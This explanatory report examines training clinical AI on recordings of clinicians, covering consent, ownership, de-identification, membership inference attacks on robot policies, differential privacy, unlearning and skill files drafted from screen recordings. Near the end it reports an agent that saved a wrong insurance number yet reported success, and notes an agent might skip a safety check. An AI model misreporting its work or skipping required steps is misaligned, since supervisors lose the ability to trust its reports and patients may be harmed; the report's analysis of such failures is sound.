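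A machine that learns by imitation would copy any changes in behavior that the camera caused. This can help, since a doctor who searches the bowel more carefully on film gives the machine a better example. But a surgeon who fears a lawsuit might order an extra scan or call a colleague mainly to look careful, and the machine would learn these steps as though the patient had needed them. Guarded speech is a particular problem for recorded explanations, because a surgeon who normally tells a trainee "I don't trust this tissue" may give a textbook reason when the microphone is on. Testing the machine on more footage from the same cameras would not reveal the problem, because the surgeons behaved the same way in that footage.

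Clinicians also influence the training data by choosing what to record. *Barriers to the adoption of routine surgical video recording* (Lam, Simister and colleagues, 2024) describes a voluntary scheme in ten London operating rooms, where staff uploaded only 57 videos in 31 weeks. Staff often forgot to start the device, and those interviewed expected colleagues to fear exposing a poor performance. *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package* describes another project, in which a family practitioner admitted to filming patients who seemed likely to agree. Training data drawn from such recordings would contain too few awkward cases.

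For *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice*, doctors at one US hospital gave written consent to filming over a six-week period but were not told which procedures the researchers were recording. This meant the researchers could get more natural footage without recording people secretly.

### Ranking, discipline and lawsuits

*Integrating Image-Based Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room* (Nguyen, Holderread and colleagues, 2025) is Houston Methodist's account of introducing a recording system in more than 50 operating rooms across several hospitals. The system can track delays, safety events and differences in performance between surgeons. Staff worried that patients' lawyers would obtain the recordings, that personnel managers would use them in investigations, and that doctors would give trainees less honest feedback.

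In response, the hospital allows only the chief quality officer, the department chair and the head of the operating-room committee to watch footage from the first incision to the closing of the skin, and it tells the surgeon whenever they do. They watched such footage fewer than ten times in the first full year. The hospital deletes video after at most 30 days and sound after 7, and its administrators have promised not to use either to punish staff.

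These rules protect surgeons better than nurses, because management decides who may watch the room being prepared and cleaned, when nurses and technicians do much of their work. The rules are also provisional, and hospital committees can approve new viewers and uses. One department head was uneasy at first but now strongly supports the system. Nguyen and colleagues do not quote any nurses or trainees.

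Quick deletion makes it harder to use footage in a lawsuit, but it can also destroy evidence that would clear a surgeon. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Louisiana case in which video helped defeat a claim of poor technique after a bile-duct injury. Symptoms appeared 11 days after surgery, so a 30-day deletion limit would have left 19 days to save the recording. Footage can also mislead people who already know how the operation ended. Cahill, MacAonghusa and Nunez Duffourc (2026), in *Surgery is Thinking*, warn that AI analysis could later pick out anatomy that no unaided surgeon would have noticed at the time.

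Deleting footage also conflicts with training a machine, which requires a large and lasting collection. Houston Methodist was considering AI research only on footage from before the incision and after the closure. A hospital with similar rules that later wanted to train a surgical robot would have to keep footage it had promised to delete, so it should ask staff for consent again. Brennan and Kirby (2023), in *Intraoperative video recording in otolaryngology for surgical education*, argue that trainees and surgeons need to give informed consent just as patients do, because recordings may affect their assessments and careers. Pescio and colleagues add that surgeons should know when their data train a model or serve as a benchmark for others, and should be able to appeal if such measurements affect their certification.

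### Who owns a recording of skill

| Claimant | Basis of the claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It supplies the room, equipment and staff, and may hold the recording as a medical record | Owning the file does not cancel the privacy rights of the people in it |
| Surgeon | The recording captures judgement and movement that took years to learn | Employers often own what staff produce at work, and the law seldom lets anyone own a technique |
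| Patient | The recording shows the patient's body and illness | Patients usually have rights of privacy and access rather than ownership |
| Developer | It pays for the labelling, computing and testing that produce a working system | Rights in the finished model do not prove that it could lawfully use the recordings |

Opinions about who should own the recordings are as divided as the claims. Walsh and colleagues found 11 publications that debated ownership and reached very different answers. Lam and colleagues interviewed 13 people, 12 of whom favoured ownership by the hospital, and the three patients among them saw little use in owning a video. But *Computer vision in surgery* cites interviews with 49 patients, 88% of whom felt that any ownership belonged to them. Both groups are small, and people may mean different things by "own". For example, a patient may want a say in who sees the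 video but have no interest in selling it.

Intellectual property law doesn't settle the matter either. According to *Data Ownership in the AI-Powered Integrative Health Care Landscape*, patents, copyright and trade secrets each protect only some kinds of health data. Cahill and colleagues suggest that surgeons may claim credit for recordings of their decisions, but a dataset that names surgeons can't keep them anonymous. Nurses and anaesthetists are rarely mentioned in this debate, though video of the operating room records their work too.

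### Payment or a veto

The argument for paying surgeons for recordings is that their salary covers treating patients, so a hospital that sells the recordings earns a second income from the same work. The recordings may also help build a system that competes with the surgeons. A developer that would pay a volunteer to demonstrate a skill has little basis for claiming that footage of the same skill is worthless.

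However, surgeons learned their skills from older colleagues who asked for no royalties. They practised on patients who bore the risk of a beginner's mistakes, often in hospitals that taxpayers funded, and the profession expects them to teach in their turn. If clinical skill is a shared inheritance, it seems wrong for a surgeon to charge the next learner for it.

The inheritance argument defeats the claim to own a technique, but it doesn't help the developer much. If the skill belongs to everyone, a company has no better right than the surgeon to put it in a closed product and charge for it. Teaching a trainee produces one colleague, who will go on to teach others, while a company can copy a trained policy without limit. The argument therefore supports giving something back to the profession and the public, such as cheaper access for the hospitals that supplied the recordings. Individual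 royalties would be hard to calculate when a policy draws on thousands of operations. Paying experts for their time is simpler, and it suits walkthroughs because experts do extra work to make them.

Clinicians can reasonably object when an employer uses recordings to rank or replace them, even if they learned every movement from someone else, so the case for a veto doesn't depend on ownership. A veto over safety recording would go too far, because careless surgeons could use it to avoid scrutiny. It is easier to defend a veto over the use of recordings for training and over their sale, because the care of the patient being operated on doesn't depend on either.

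Requiring everyone's consent would still reduce the amount of usable data. The Swedish operating teams had six members each. If every member agreed 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would agree for only about 74% of operations. In practice the same people work together repeatedly, so one reluctant nurse could rule out every operation she attends. A developer can avoid much of this loss by using only silent video from inside the patient's body. That footage doesn't show the nurse's work, so only the surgeons who handle the instruments would need to agree.

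## Keeping identities out of recordings and trained models

Patients and staff who agree to be recorded often expect that outsiders will not learn who they are. To meet that expectation, the hospital has to de-identify the recordings before anyone trains on them, and the developers have to check the trained model, because a model can retain details of its training recordings.

### One consultation, step by step

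A video of a 15-minute visit to a family doctor might show two faces and a screen with the patient's chart. The audio would include both voices and any names mentioned, and the files would carry dates and record numbers. The University of Pennsylvania team behind the Observer library wrote a program to remove such details. *MedVidDeID* (Mopidevi, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the program on 9.9 hours of simulated visits.

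| Identifier | How the team removes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken names, dates and places | Software transcribes the sound, finds identifying words and covers each with a tone | About one word in 584 got through |
| Voices | Software alters pitch and timbre at random | No measured miss rate; some voices sounded robotic or childlike |
| Faces | Software locates 17 points on each body, tracks them and blurs the face | 7.3% of frames needed correction by hand |
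| Screens, name badges, tattoos | A human reviewer looks for them and blurs them | Software does not find them reliably; no measured miss rate |
| Metadata | The hospital's data office strips identifiers from the record entries and shifts the dates | No measured miss rate |

A leak rate of one word in 584 is about three words in a 15-minute visit. The rate is calculated from all the words spoken, so it doesn't measure the share of identifying words that leaked. If the visit contained 30 identifying words, three leaks would be one in ten. Some leaks begin with the transcript, which had 18.4% of its words wrong or missing, because the software cannot cover a name it didn't transcribe.

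The faulty frames add up to about 43 minutes of footage. They typically showed faces that were partly hidden or reflected in a mirror, or a patient who sat up suddenly. When the program blurred only faces, 20 of 40 videos passed human review at the first attempt. When it blurred the whole picture and drew stick figures over the people, 39 passed. But a machine can learn much less from this second kind of video. For example, it can learn where people stood but not which box of tablets the doctor picked up.

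People still have to review the masked video. Mopidevi and colleagues tried a second face detector as an automatic check, but it missed about 97% of the frames where faces still showed, and nearly all its alarms were false. Even so, the program saves time. Masking 15 minutes of video took 137 minutes by hand, about 100 minutes with face blurring and 49 minutes with whole-picture blurring. On the first 11 hours of real visits, Johnson and colleagues report a 91% success rate for video, close to the result for simulated frames.

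On-screen text is easier to remove when it always appears in the same place. For *REAL-Colon* (2024), a collection of bowel examination videos, hospitals edited out the on-screen patient data and cropped every frame to the endoscope's view before sending the videos to the company that labelled them. The only personal details they shared were ones such as age and sex. Video of a consulting room has no fixed border to crop to.

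### When the surgical camera leaves the body

Video from inside the abdomen shows no faces, but the camera often records outside the body, both before it goes in and when surgeons take it out to clean it. In 48 operations recorded in Strasbourg, almost a third of the frames came from outside the body. In *Preserving privacy in surgical video analysis using a deep learning classifier*, Lavanchy, Vardazaryan and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find these frames and tested it on three sets of operations, using one frame per second.

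The program missed 557 of the roughly 39,000 frames filmed outside the body, or about one in 70. At one Italian hospital it missed about one in nine. The paper makes a less useful comparison, reporting the misses as 0.50% of 111,974 total frames. Its three test sets add up to 211,974, which would make the figure 0.26%. The program misclassified images of a bloodstained glove and of a camera being cleaned in a flask because they looked like the inside of a patient. Only three of the missed frames might have identified staff, and none revealed the patient or the date. Lavanchy and colleagues still want a person to check each video before anyone stores or shares it.

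*Automated analysis of intraoperative phase in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a commercial system that pixelates scenes filmed outside the patient's body while the video uploads, so it never stores a clear version of them. For *LEMON* (2025), a large collection of surgical video, the developers also had to mask labels displayed over the operation itself. Their detector scored 79% on a standard accuracy measure, and they checked the remaining videos by hand.

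Footage of open surgery is harder to anonymize because faces and hands appear alongside the wound. In *EgoSurgery-Phase* (Fujii, 2024), removing identifying frames cut 28 hours of footage from surgeons' head cameras to 15. The team also blurred patients' faces and kept only one frame every two seconds, a rate that loses most of the hand movement a robot would need to imitate. In footage from fixed room cameras, surgical masks and equipment often hide part of a face, and *DisguisOR* reports that face anonymization software tends to fail on partly hidden faces.

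### Recognising people by how they move

Blurring a face doesn't disguise how a person stands, walks or holds a needle. One proposed solution is to replace ordinary video with depth data, which record how far each surface is from the camera. *Privacy-Preserving Operating Room Workflow Analysis using Digital Twins* (2025) calls scenes built from depth and object labels "fully de-identified". Gerats, Wolterink and Broeders likewise write in *Automated surgical workflow recognition in privacy-preserving depth videos of the operating room* (2025) that depth cameras do not capture the fine detail that would identify people.

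*Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on both claims. The researchers filmed 11 simulated knee operations over six months, with 13 professionals in ordinary surgical dress. Using three-dimensional body shapes from depth cameras, their program identified the right person 86% of the time from clips of three seconds or less, compared with about 8% for guessing. With colour video, it was right only 70% of the time, because gowns and masks make people look alike, whereas depth data preserve their true height and build. A version trained on people walking outdoors was still right 75% of the time in the operating room.

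The program needed ten labelled clips of each person and had to choose among only 13 people. A stranger with one depth video could not name the surgeon, but a colleague or employer with other footage of the surgeon might. Wang and colleagues also used five cameras, and less detailed depth images may reveal less about a person's identity.

The way surgeons move their instruments can also identify them. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) tested whether these movements could be used to recognise a surgical robot's operator, as a safeguard against intruders. One second of motion identified the operator 93% of the time among seven people doing practice stitches, and 81% of the time among five people tying knots. The program had already learned from labelled recordings of each person doing the same exercise, and it would probably do worse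 with hundreds of surgeons operating on real patients. But a developer can't simply remove the identifying motion, since it is what the machine is supposed to learn.

Medical facts alone can identify a patient. If a hospital separates one pair of conjoined twins in a year, anyone who read about it in the newspaper can recognise a recording of the operation. Shifting dates offers limited protection because the intervals between events usually stay the same. A relative who knows that a patient went home, returned nine days later and had a second operation the next morning could recognise that sequence even with the dates changed.

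### The American list and the European test

The US law HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient data. Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face pictures, voice prints and all parts of a date except the year. It must also not know of any way the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The safe harbor list covers patients and their relatives, employers and households, but not the people treating them, so a film that names the surgeon can still meet the standard.

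The GDPR's test for anonymity covers everyone in the recording. Under recital 26, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and available technology. No checklist can guarantee this, and data that are anonymous now may become identifiable as recognition software improves. *Ensuring privacy protection in the era of big laparoscopic video data* argues that hospitals could share perfectly anonymised surgical video without consent, because the GDPR would not apply to it. This is correct, but few surgical videos are perfectly anonymous if a surgeon's movements can identify her.

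Whether a film is personal data can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that coded data may be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A hospital that keeps the staff rota could match a masked film to a surgeon, but a developer might be unable to unless the surgeon has posted teaching videos online. Official advice doesn't always help hospitals apply such rules. Lear (2023) found that UK guidelines agree on consent, privacy and storage for recordings of patients but give little detail on how to put them into practice.

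### What a trained model can reveal

A model has *memorised* a training example if it has stored that example closely enough to reproduce it. Policies trained on a few demonstrations may do this routinely. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and Sznaier Camps, 2025) argues that a common kind of robot policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current scene and replaying the action recorded with it. When shown pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy still produced actions from its training data. On small datasets, a real lookup table performed just as well. A surgical policy that worked this way would replay one surgeon's movements, which might identify her.

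*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker usually has the record already, so the attack doesn't reveal a recording they haven't seen. It can still do harm if being in the training set reveals something sensitive about a person, for instance when a company trained the model only on patients from an HIV clinic. Patients and hospitals could also use membership inference to check whether a company trained on their recordings without permission.

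Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested such attacks on policies that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained each policy on half of a set of demonstrations and held back the other half. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction from each demonstration and measured how far its action was from the recorded one. The error tended to be smaller on demonstrations the policy had trained on.

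Each attack's score is the probability that it ranks a training record above a held-back one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against OpenVLA, a widely used policy, the attack scored 0.92 on single moments and almost exactly 1 on whole demonstrations. A simpler attack, which ignored the recorded actions and measured only how smoothly the policy moved, scored 0.999 against OpenVLA but only about 0.61 against a second policy. None of these attacks needed access to the weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have stopped them.

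Each policy was trained on only about 200 demonstrations, none of them clinical, and each demonstration was repeated many times during training. Policies trained on larger and more varied collections would probably leak less, but many hospital projects will have only small ones.

Peng and colleagues could not remove the leak without a large loss of performance. The attack on single moments scored 0.50 before training on the demonstrations and 0.80 after 1,000 training steps, when the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks. The score rose to about 0.92 by the time success reached about 70%. Adding noise to the robot's movements reduced the leak but badly damaged its performance, and would also be dangerous in surgery. The best defence they tried, switching off parts of the network at random, lowered the score to 0.72 and kept success at 67%.

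Evidence from medical policies is much weaker. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, trained a model to predict a surgeon's next gesture and reported that an attack could perfectly identify the profiles of surgeons in the model's training data. But they had given the model each surgeon's identity number and skill score, and they tested the attack against artificial profiles instead of profiles of real surgeons who weren't in the training data. The result shows only that real profiles differ from invented ones, which leaves open whether an outsider could tell which surgeons' recordings went into an ordinary policy.

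### Differential privacy and local training

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the protection fails. Suppose that δ is zero and that an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's recording was in the training set. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% sure if ε is 1, and 99.97% sure if ε is 8.

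Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights and then adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially where data are scarce. For example, a hospital can publish a count of patients with ε at 0.1 by adding noise that shifts the number by 10 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 10 useless, and the Ankara team had only 10 flaps with failing arterial supply.

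*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh et al., 2024) compared private and ordinary training on 193,311 chest X-rays. Private training was less accurate, and the loss appeared to be greatest for difficult diagnoses. A surgical policy trained privately could lose the most accuracy in rare emergencies.

Developers also have to decide whom they are protecting. If a differential privacy guarantee covers each operation with an ε of 0.1, a surgeon who appears in 300 operations has a combined limit of 30, which gives her no useful protection. To protect her, developers have to treat all her operations as one person's data and add much more noise.

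Training inside the hospital addresses a different risk, that the developer will lose, sell or reuse the recordings. The developer never receives them, and the hospital controls who sees them and when to delete them. Several hospitals can also train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of recordings, which is called federated learning. But the finished weights still leave the hospital, and local training doesn't stop attacks that work by observing a policy's actions. The exchanged updates can leak information too. Local training also doesn't hide staff from their colleagues, who are the people most likely to recognise them.

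### Following a withdrawal through the system

Suppose a patient withdraws consent six months after a filmed visit. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The patient can ask the hospital to erase the data if the hospital has no other legal ground for keeping it, unless erasure would seriously impair the research it is used for. Under HIPAA, a patient can revoke an authorisation but can't undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. In practice, the recording is harder to remove the more widely it has been shared and used.

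The raw recording is the easiest to delete, as long as the hospital knows about every copy, including any in backups, on the camera's memory card or with the company that supplied the screen recorder.

De-identification makes it harder to remove a patient's video from the dataset when the patient withdraws consent. To find the video, someone has to keep a key that links names to visit numbers. A hospital that destroys the key protects everyone better but can no longer honour a withdrawal. Even with the key, it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. According to Penn Engineering's *New Video Dataset to Advance AI for Health Care* (2025), the Observer team plans to make researchers apply for access, so it will at least know whom to contact.

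An editor can search a skill file for the patient's name or details copied from the chart and delete them. An instruction to order a scan after twelve months contains nothing about the patient. The whole file may derive from the expert's explanation, so the two sides should agree beforehand what will happen to it if she withdraws.

A trained model's weights cannot be searched or edited as recordings can. The most reliable remedy is for developers to delete the recording and fully retrain the model from a starting point that never included it. This can be practical when the starting point is an existing general model. Peng and colleagues needed 17 to 28 hours on four specialised processors to train each of their OpenVLA policies this way. For a clinical system, repeating the safety tests might cost more than repeating the training. Removal is harder if the recording was used to train the general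 model itself, because rebuilding that model could be extremely expensive.

Developers can plan ahead to reduce the retraining needed when a patient withdraws. For example, they can divide 1,000 recordings into ten groups, train a separate model on each group, and combine the models' answers. They then retrain only the model that used the withdrawn patient's recording. But each model learns from a tenth of the data, so the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on all of it.

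*Approximate unlearning* adjusts a model's existing weights to cancel a recording's influence, for example by training the model to do worse on that recording while preserving its performance on others. This is faster than retraining from scratch, but it may leave traces of the recording or damage related skills.

An inspector can check full retraining by comparing the list of recordings used in the new run with the list of withdrawals, and can repeat the run if in doubt. Approximate unlearning is harder to check. Researchers compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the recording, but a developer who had retrained would not need the adjusted model. The usual substitute is a membership inference attack, and if it fails, the inspector learns only that this attack failed. When Peng and colleagues encoded a policy's actions more finely, the score of one attack fell from 0.91 to 0.76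 while another stayed above 0.90, so an inspector who ran only the weaker attack would have underestimated the leak.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both orders followed the company's alleged wrongdoing and neither involved clinical recordings, so they don't establish that a hospital must retrain a model when one patient withdraws.

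Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if its developer can show that people are very unlikely to be able to identify individuals or extract their data from it. A model does not qualify merely because it consists of numbers. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities can order the company to erase the dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate.

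### Deleting recordings or keeping them as evidence

The simplest protection against a leak is to delete the recordings. Houston Methodist, for example, keeps video for no more than 30 days, so a breach after that can't expose it. Clinicians may also behave more naturally if they know the video will soon be deleted.

But deletion destroys the evidence of what a machine learned from. Researchers found that a robot was choosing its movement by the colour of the background, and they could repair the fault because they still had the demonstrations. Without the recordings, a supervisor can't check whether an expert's stated reason fits what was on the screen. And if a hospital deletes all its recordings after training, it can't retrain the model without a patient who later withdraws. It would have to choose between approximate unlearning and scrapping the model, so the deletion policy would leave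 that patient with a weaker remedy, even though it was meant to protect everyone.

Heavy masking causes a milder version of the same problem. Staff at a Zurich intensive care unit are allowed to store only blurred video. Emberger, Boss and colleagues report in *Video object detection for privacy-preserving patient monitoring in intensive care* (2023) that this severely limits software's ability to detect treatments or changes in a patient's condition. A person checking the same video would also miss much of that information.

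Developers can at least record what they removed. *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2025) omits scenes outside the abdomen from its videos of eight gallbladder operations and provides a list of the cuts. A user who sees an instrument suddenly change position can check whether footage was cut at that point.

| Arrangement | Protection | What others can check | Main weakness |
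|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted archive | Only approved people see the recordings, and the archive can log each viewing | Any demonstration, including ones linked to a later failure | One breach could expose everything |
| Time limit | Exposure ends on a fixed date | Everything until that date, then nothing | Some faults appear only after years of use |
| Retained sample | Most recordings disappear | Common faults in the training data | Rare faults and individual disputes |

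Every patient and staff member recorded for *Egosurg* (2025), a project that reconstructs operations from room cameras, gave written consent. The team still keeps the videos private and offers other researchers de-identified data on request. Those researchers can check the team's calculations, but they can't check whether the de-identified data represent the operations accurately. The team would have to let an independent inspector watch the original videos under supervision to check that.

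A retained sample is more likely to include common faults than rare ones. Suppose a hospital keeps 100 recordings chosen at random from 5,000. If 2% of the recordings show a dangerous shortcut, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% show it, the chance is about 10%. The hospital could improve the odds by also keeping every recording linked to a complication, but patients who had a bad outcome would then bear more of the privacy risk.

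For expert walkthroughs, a restricted archive is usually the best choice. There are few recordings, the participants can agree to long storage in advance, and the developer will need the recordings to correct or retrain the system for as long as it is in use. Footage of observed practice may include thousands of patients and staff who never expected to appear in a permanent collection. A hospital that trains on such footage could keep all of it until the system has passed its tests and completed an agreed period of use, and then keep only a sample.

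## Written skills made from screen recordings: how they are drafted, checked and edited

The recording of an expert walkthrough may have to stay in a restricted archive, but colleagues can read, test and correct the skill file made from it. In June 2026, OpenAI released Record & Replay, which drafts such files from a screen recording, and Anthropic released its own version, Record a skill, a month later. Both run only on Macs.

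### From the recording to a saved file

A user of OpenAI's Record & Replay first explains the goal and which details will change between runs. The user then approves a request to record, does the task and stops the recording. The software captures the user's actions and the window contents. Codex, OpenAI's agent, uses this material to draft a file that *Introducing Record & Replay* calls an "inspectable, editable skill". OpenAI advises users to refine the draft by adding hidden preferences, such as default values and decision points, so it evidently expects a demonstration to leave some of these out.

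The "Record a skill" feature also captures speech if the user leaves the microphone on. A recording can last about ten minutes. Anthropic's model, Claude, then proposes a skill on a card with buttons to save or dismiss it. The user has to expand the card to read the text, so someone in a hurry could save the skill without reading it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead.

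Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots until the user deletes the task they belong to, but does not retain the video or sound. This reduces the privacy risk, but a later reviewer can't hear the narration or tell from the screenshots how long the expert looked at something. OpenAI's guide gives no separate retention period for recordings.

OpenAI has since added Computer History, a feature that doesn't need a deliberate demonstration. According to tbreak, it builds a daily timeline of what people do on their computers, without capturing the screen or sound, and suggests a skill when it finds a repeated workflow. A skill file made this way comes from observed practice, without anyone having explained the steps.

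### When the screen shows a patient's record

Both companies warn users not to show sensitive information while recording. A clinician recording real work can hardly follow that advice, because an open chart usually displays the patient's name, date of birth and record number. The window behind it may list everyone else in the clinic that day.

In the United States, a hospital that sends identifiable patient data to a vendor generally needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the vendor to protect the data. Anthropic offers this agreement only to Enterprise customers, according to its *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. The recorder works on the Pro, Max and Team plans but not on Enterprise, so under Anthropic's published terms no plan includes both the recorder and the agreement. Even on Enterprise, Cowork, the part of the app that contains the recorder on other plans, needs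 further configuration before the agreement covers it.

OpenAI's terms are less clear. OpenAI offered Record & Replay to Business plan customers, according to *ChatGPT Business* (2026), but its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) rules out using that plan or the consumer plans for patient data. For eligible plans, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* covers creating skills and using Codex on the customer's own computer. It explicitly excludes Computer History but doesn't mention Record & Replay, and unlisted features are not automatically covered. A hospital would therefore need written confirmation before recording a real chart, and would remain responsible for securing the computer.

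These terms can change within months. The July guide excluded the cloud version of Codex, but the list included it by November. Availability also varies by region. At launch, OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

For now, it is safer to record the expert using a training copy of the record system with an invented patient. But an invented chart contains only the complications its author thought of. If it has no drug interactions or missing results, the recording won't show how the expert handles them.

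*Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create written skills without recording clinicians. An agent practised in a simulated record system with synthetic patients, and a second model judged each step and wrote a general rule explaining why it was right or wrong. With these rules, a model small enough for a hospital to run locally gained 22.67 percentage points on a test of record-system tasks. But the rules depend on the second model's judgements of good practice, which may differ from a pharmacist's.

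### An invented example: adjusting a warfarin dose

The following case is invented, and its numbers are not clinical advice. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot to form, so clinics adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR. The result rises as blood takes longer to clot.

A pharmacist records herself adjusting a patient's dose because his INR, which should be between 2 and 3, has reached 3.6. "The clotting test is high," she says, "so I'm cutting the weekly dose by ten percent and repeating the test in a week." Before typing the new dose, she glances at the medication list, already open beside the results, to see whether he has just started an antibiotic that raises the INR. He hasn't, so she doesn't mention it or click on anything.

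| Part of the skill file | Drafted rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before changing the dose | No instruction | Read the medication list. If the patient has started an antibiotic since the last INR test, or the list will not open, leave the dose alone and contact the pharmacist immediately. |
| Changing the dose | If the INR is above the target range, reduce the weekly dose by 10%. | If the INR is from 3.1 to 4.0 and the patient has no new antibiotic, reduce the weekly dose by 10%. If it is above 4.0, contact the pharmacist immediately. |
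| Follow-up | Book another INR test in seven days. | Book another INR test in seven days. |
| Final check | Confirm that the record shows the new dose. | Confirm that the record shows the new dose, the test date and the result of the antibiotic check. |

The drafted rule accurately describes what the pharmacist said and did, but it could be dangerous for a patient on a new antibiotic. The INR might keep rising during the course despite the small dose reduction, and the lower dose might be too low once the course ended.

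The draft also applies the same 10% cut to an INR of 3.6 and an INR of 9, because a recording of one patient can't show where the rule stops applying. This second fault is easier to find, because a reader who sees "above the target range" can ask how far above, while nothing in the draft would prompt them to ask about antibiotics.

A reviewer could still find the missing check by asking the pharmacist what would have changed her decision. The screenshots are less helpful, because the medication list was open throughout and they don't show when she read it. A better method is to give both the agent and the pharmacist an altered case, with the same INR but an antibiotic started three days earlier. The agent follows the draft and lowers the dose, while the pharmacist stops to investigate. Their disagreement reveals the gap even if she has forgotten that she makes the check.

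Someone has to think of changing the antibiotic, though. A clinic can rely less on that insight by running the file on past cases in a secure test system and reviewing each case where the agent and the pharmacist chose differently.

### How well drafted instructions work

Files drafted from recordings help agents. *Work2Skill* (2026) tested them with 350 demonstrations of ordinary, non-clinical computer tasks, totaling about eight and a half hours. The recorder stored screen video, mouse and keyboard events, and the names of on-screen controls where the software provided them. The drafting agent could revisit any part of the recording while writing. If the evidence left a point unclear, its instructions required it to add a conditional check or state the limitation.

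On 64 office and personal tasks, the model GPT-5.5 fully completed 23% without a skill file and 48% with one. Gains on the other 286 tasks were smaller, between 1 and 8 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.5's success rate on the 64 tasks fell by 14 to 22 points when the researchers withheld the screenshots, the names of the controls or the keyboard log from the agent that drafted the skill file.

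The researchers also altered the 64 tasks and reused the original files. A flight booking, for example, might have a new destination, date and seat preference. The files still raised full success by 6 to 9 points compared with using no file. A clinic would need harder variants too, including some in which the right action is to stop. Work2Skill's final check confirms that a file has the required structure and that the drafting agent has reread it. It does not check whether the instructions are correct, so it would not find the missing antibiotic rule.

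Expert-written instructions can work considerably better than unedited drafts. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compared expert-written instructions with ones that a model drafted from a single screen recording, using 28 tasks built in Windows software, including registering patients and adding dental billing codes. Both versions had the same starting point, goal and details to enter. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks with the expert instructions and 14 with the drafts. Three other agents also did worse with the drafts, while two that rarely succeeded with either version changed little. Each agent attempted each task once with each version, so small differences may be due to chance.

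Most of the extra failures were harmless because the agent stopped without damaging any records. Opus left unwanted changes or wrong answers in three tasks with each set of instructions. Nobody edited the drafts, so human review might have recovered some of the lost performance.

The recordings showed the screen and highlighted mouse clicks but included no separate keyboard log. Reintjes and colleagues warn that such recordings can miss keyboard shortcuts, brief messages and experts' unstated assumptions. They did not measure how much each omission contributed to the failures.

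One agent registered a dental patient and reported success, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A program caught the error by comparing the database before and after the run. The agent's report looked plausible, so a supervisor who read nothing else could easily have approved the registration.

### Following a recording closely or loosely

An agent that repeats a recording exactly is predictable, but it can't adapt to a different patient. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Software drafts a description of each recorded step, and a person or an AI agent checks the descriptions against the screenshots. The reviewer also decides which typed text may change in later runs, but should not add, remove or reorder actions. If the recording contains a mistake, the preferred fix is to record the task again.

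On one Mac, the system completed all 50 replays of five everyday workflows, such as creating a note and playing music. It can also check that each action had the expected effect on the screen before continuing. But a fixed sequence of actions would lower the warfarin dose whether or not the patient was taking an antibiotic. Song and colleagues also recommend keeping search terms fixed, because changing them could make later buttons harder to find. That would work poorly in a clinic, where staff search for a different patient each time.

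Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) divides each demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a completion test. The agent sees detailed steps only for the current subtask, and if the live screen differs from the demonstration, it follows the screen. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the full success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. Those demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks by a strong AI agent, so the result doesn't show how well the system learns from people.

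This flexibility helps when a window looks different or a button has moved. But an agent that may skip steps it considers unnecessary might skip the antibiotic check, since the record system would accept the new dose either way. The corrected warfarin file therefore includes the result of the check in the final test. The UI-Mate app also lets users view a trace of the agent's actions, which could help them notice that the agent never opened the medication list.

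### Why correct instructions do not guarantee correct behaviour

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more guidance than a ten-minute recording could supply. They worked with clinicians and operations leaders at Johns Hopkins Medicine to develop a handbook of 1,290 documents covering workflows, software, medical policies and insurance rules. The 75 test tasks involve requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and planning care with patients.

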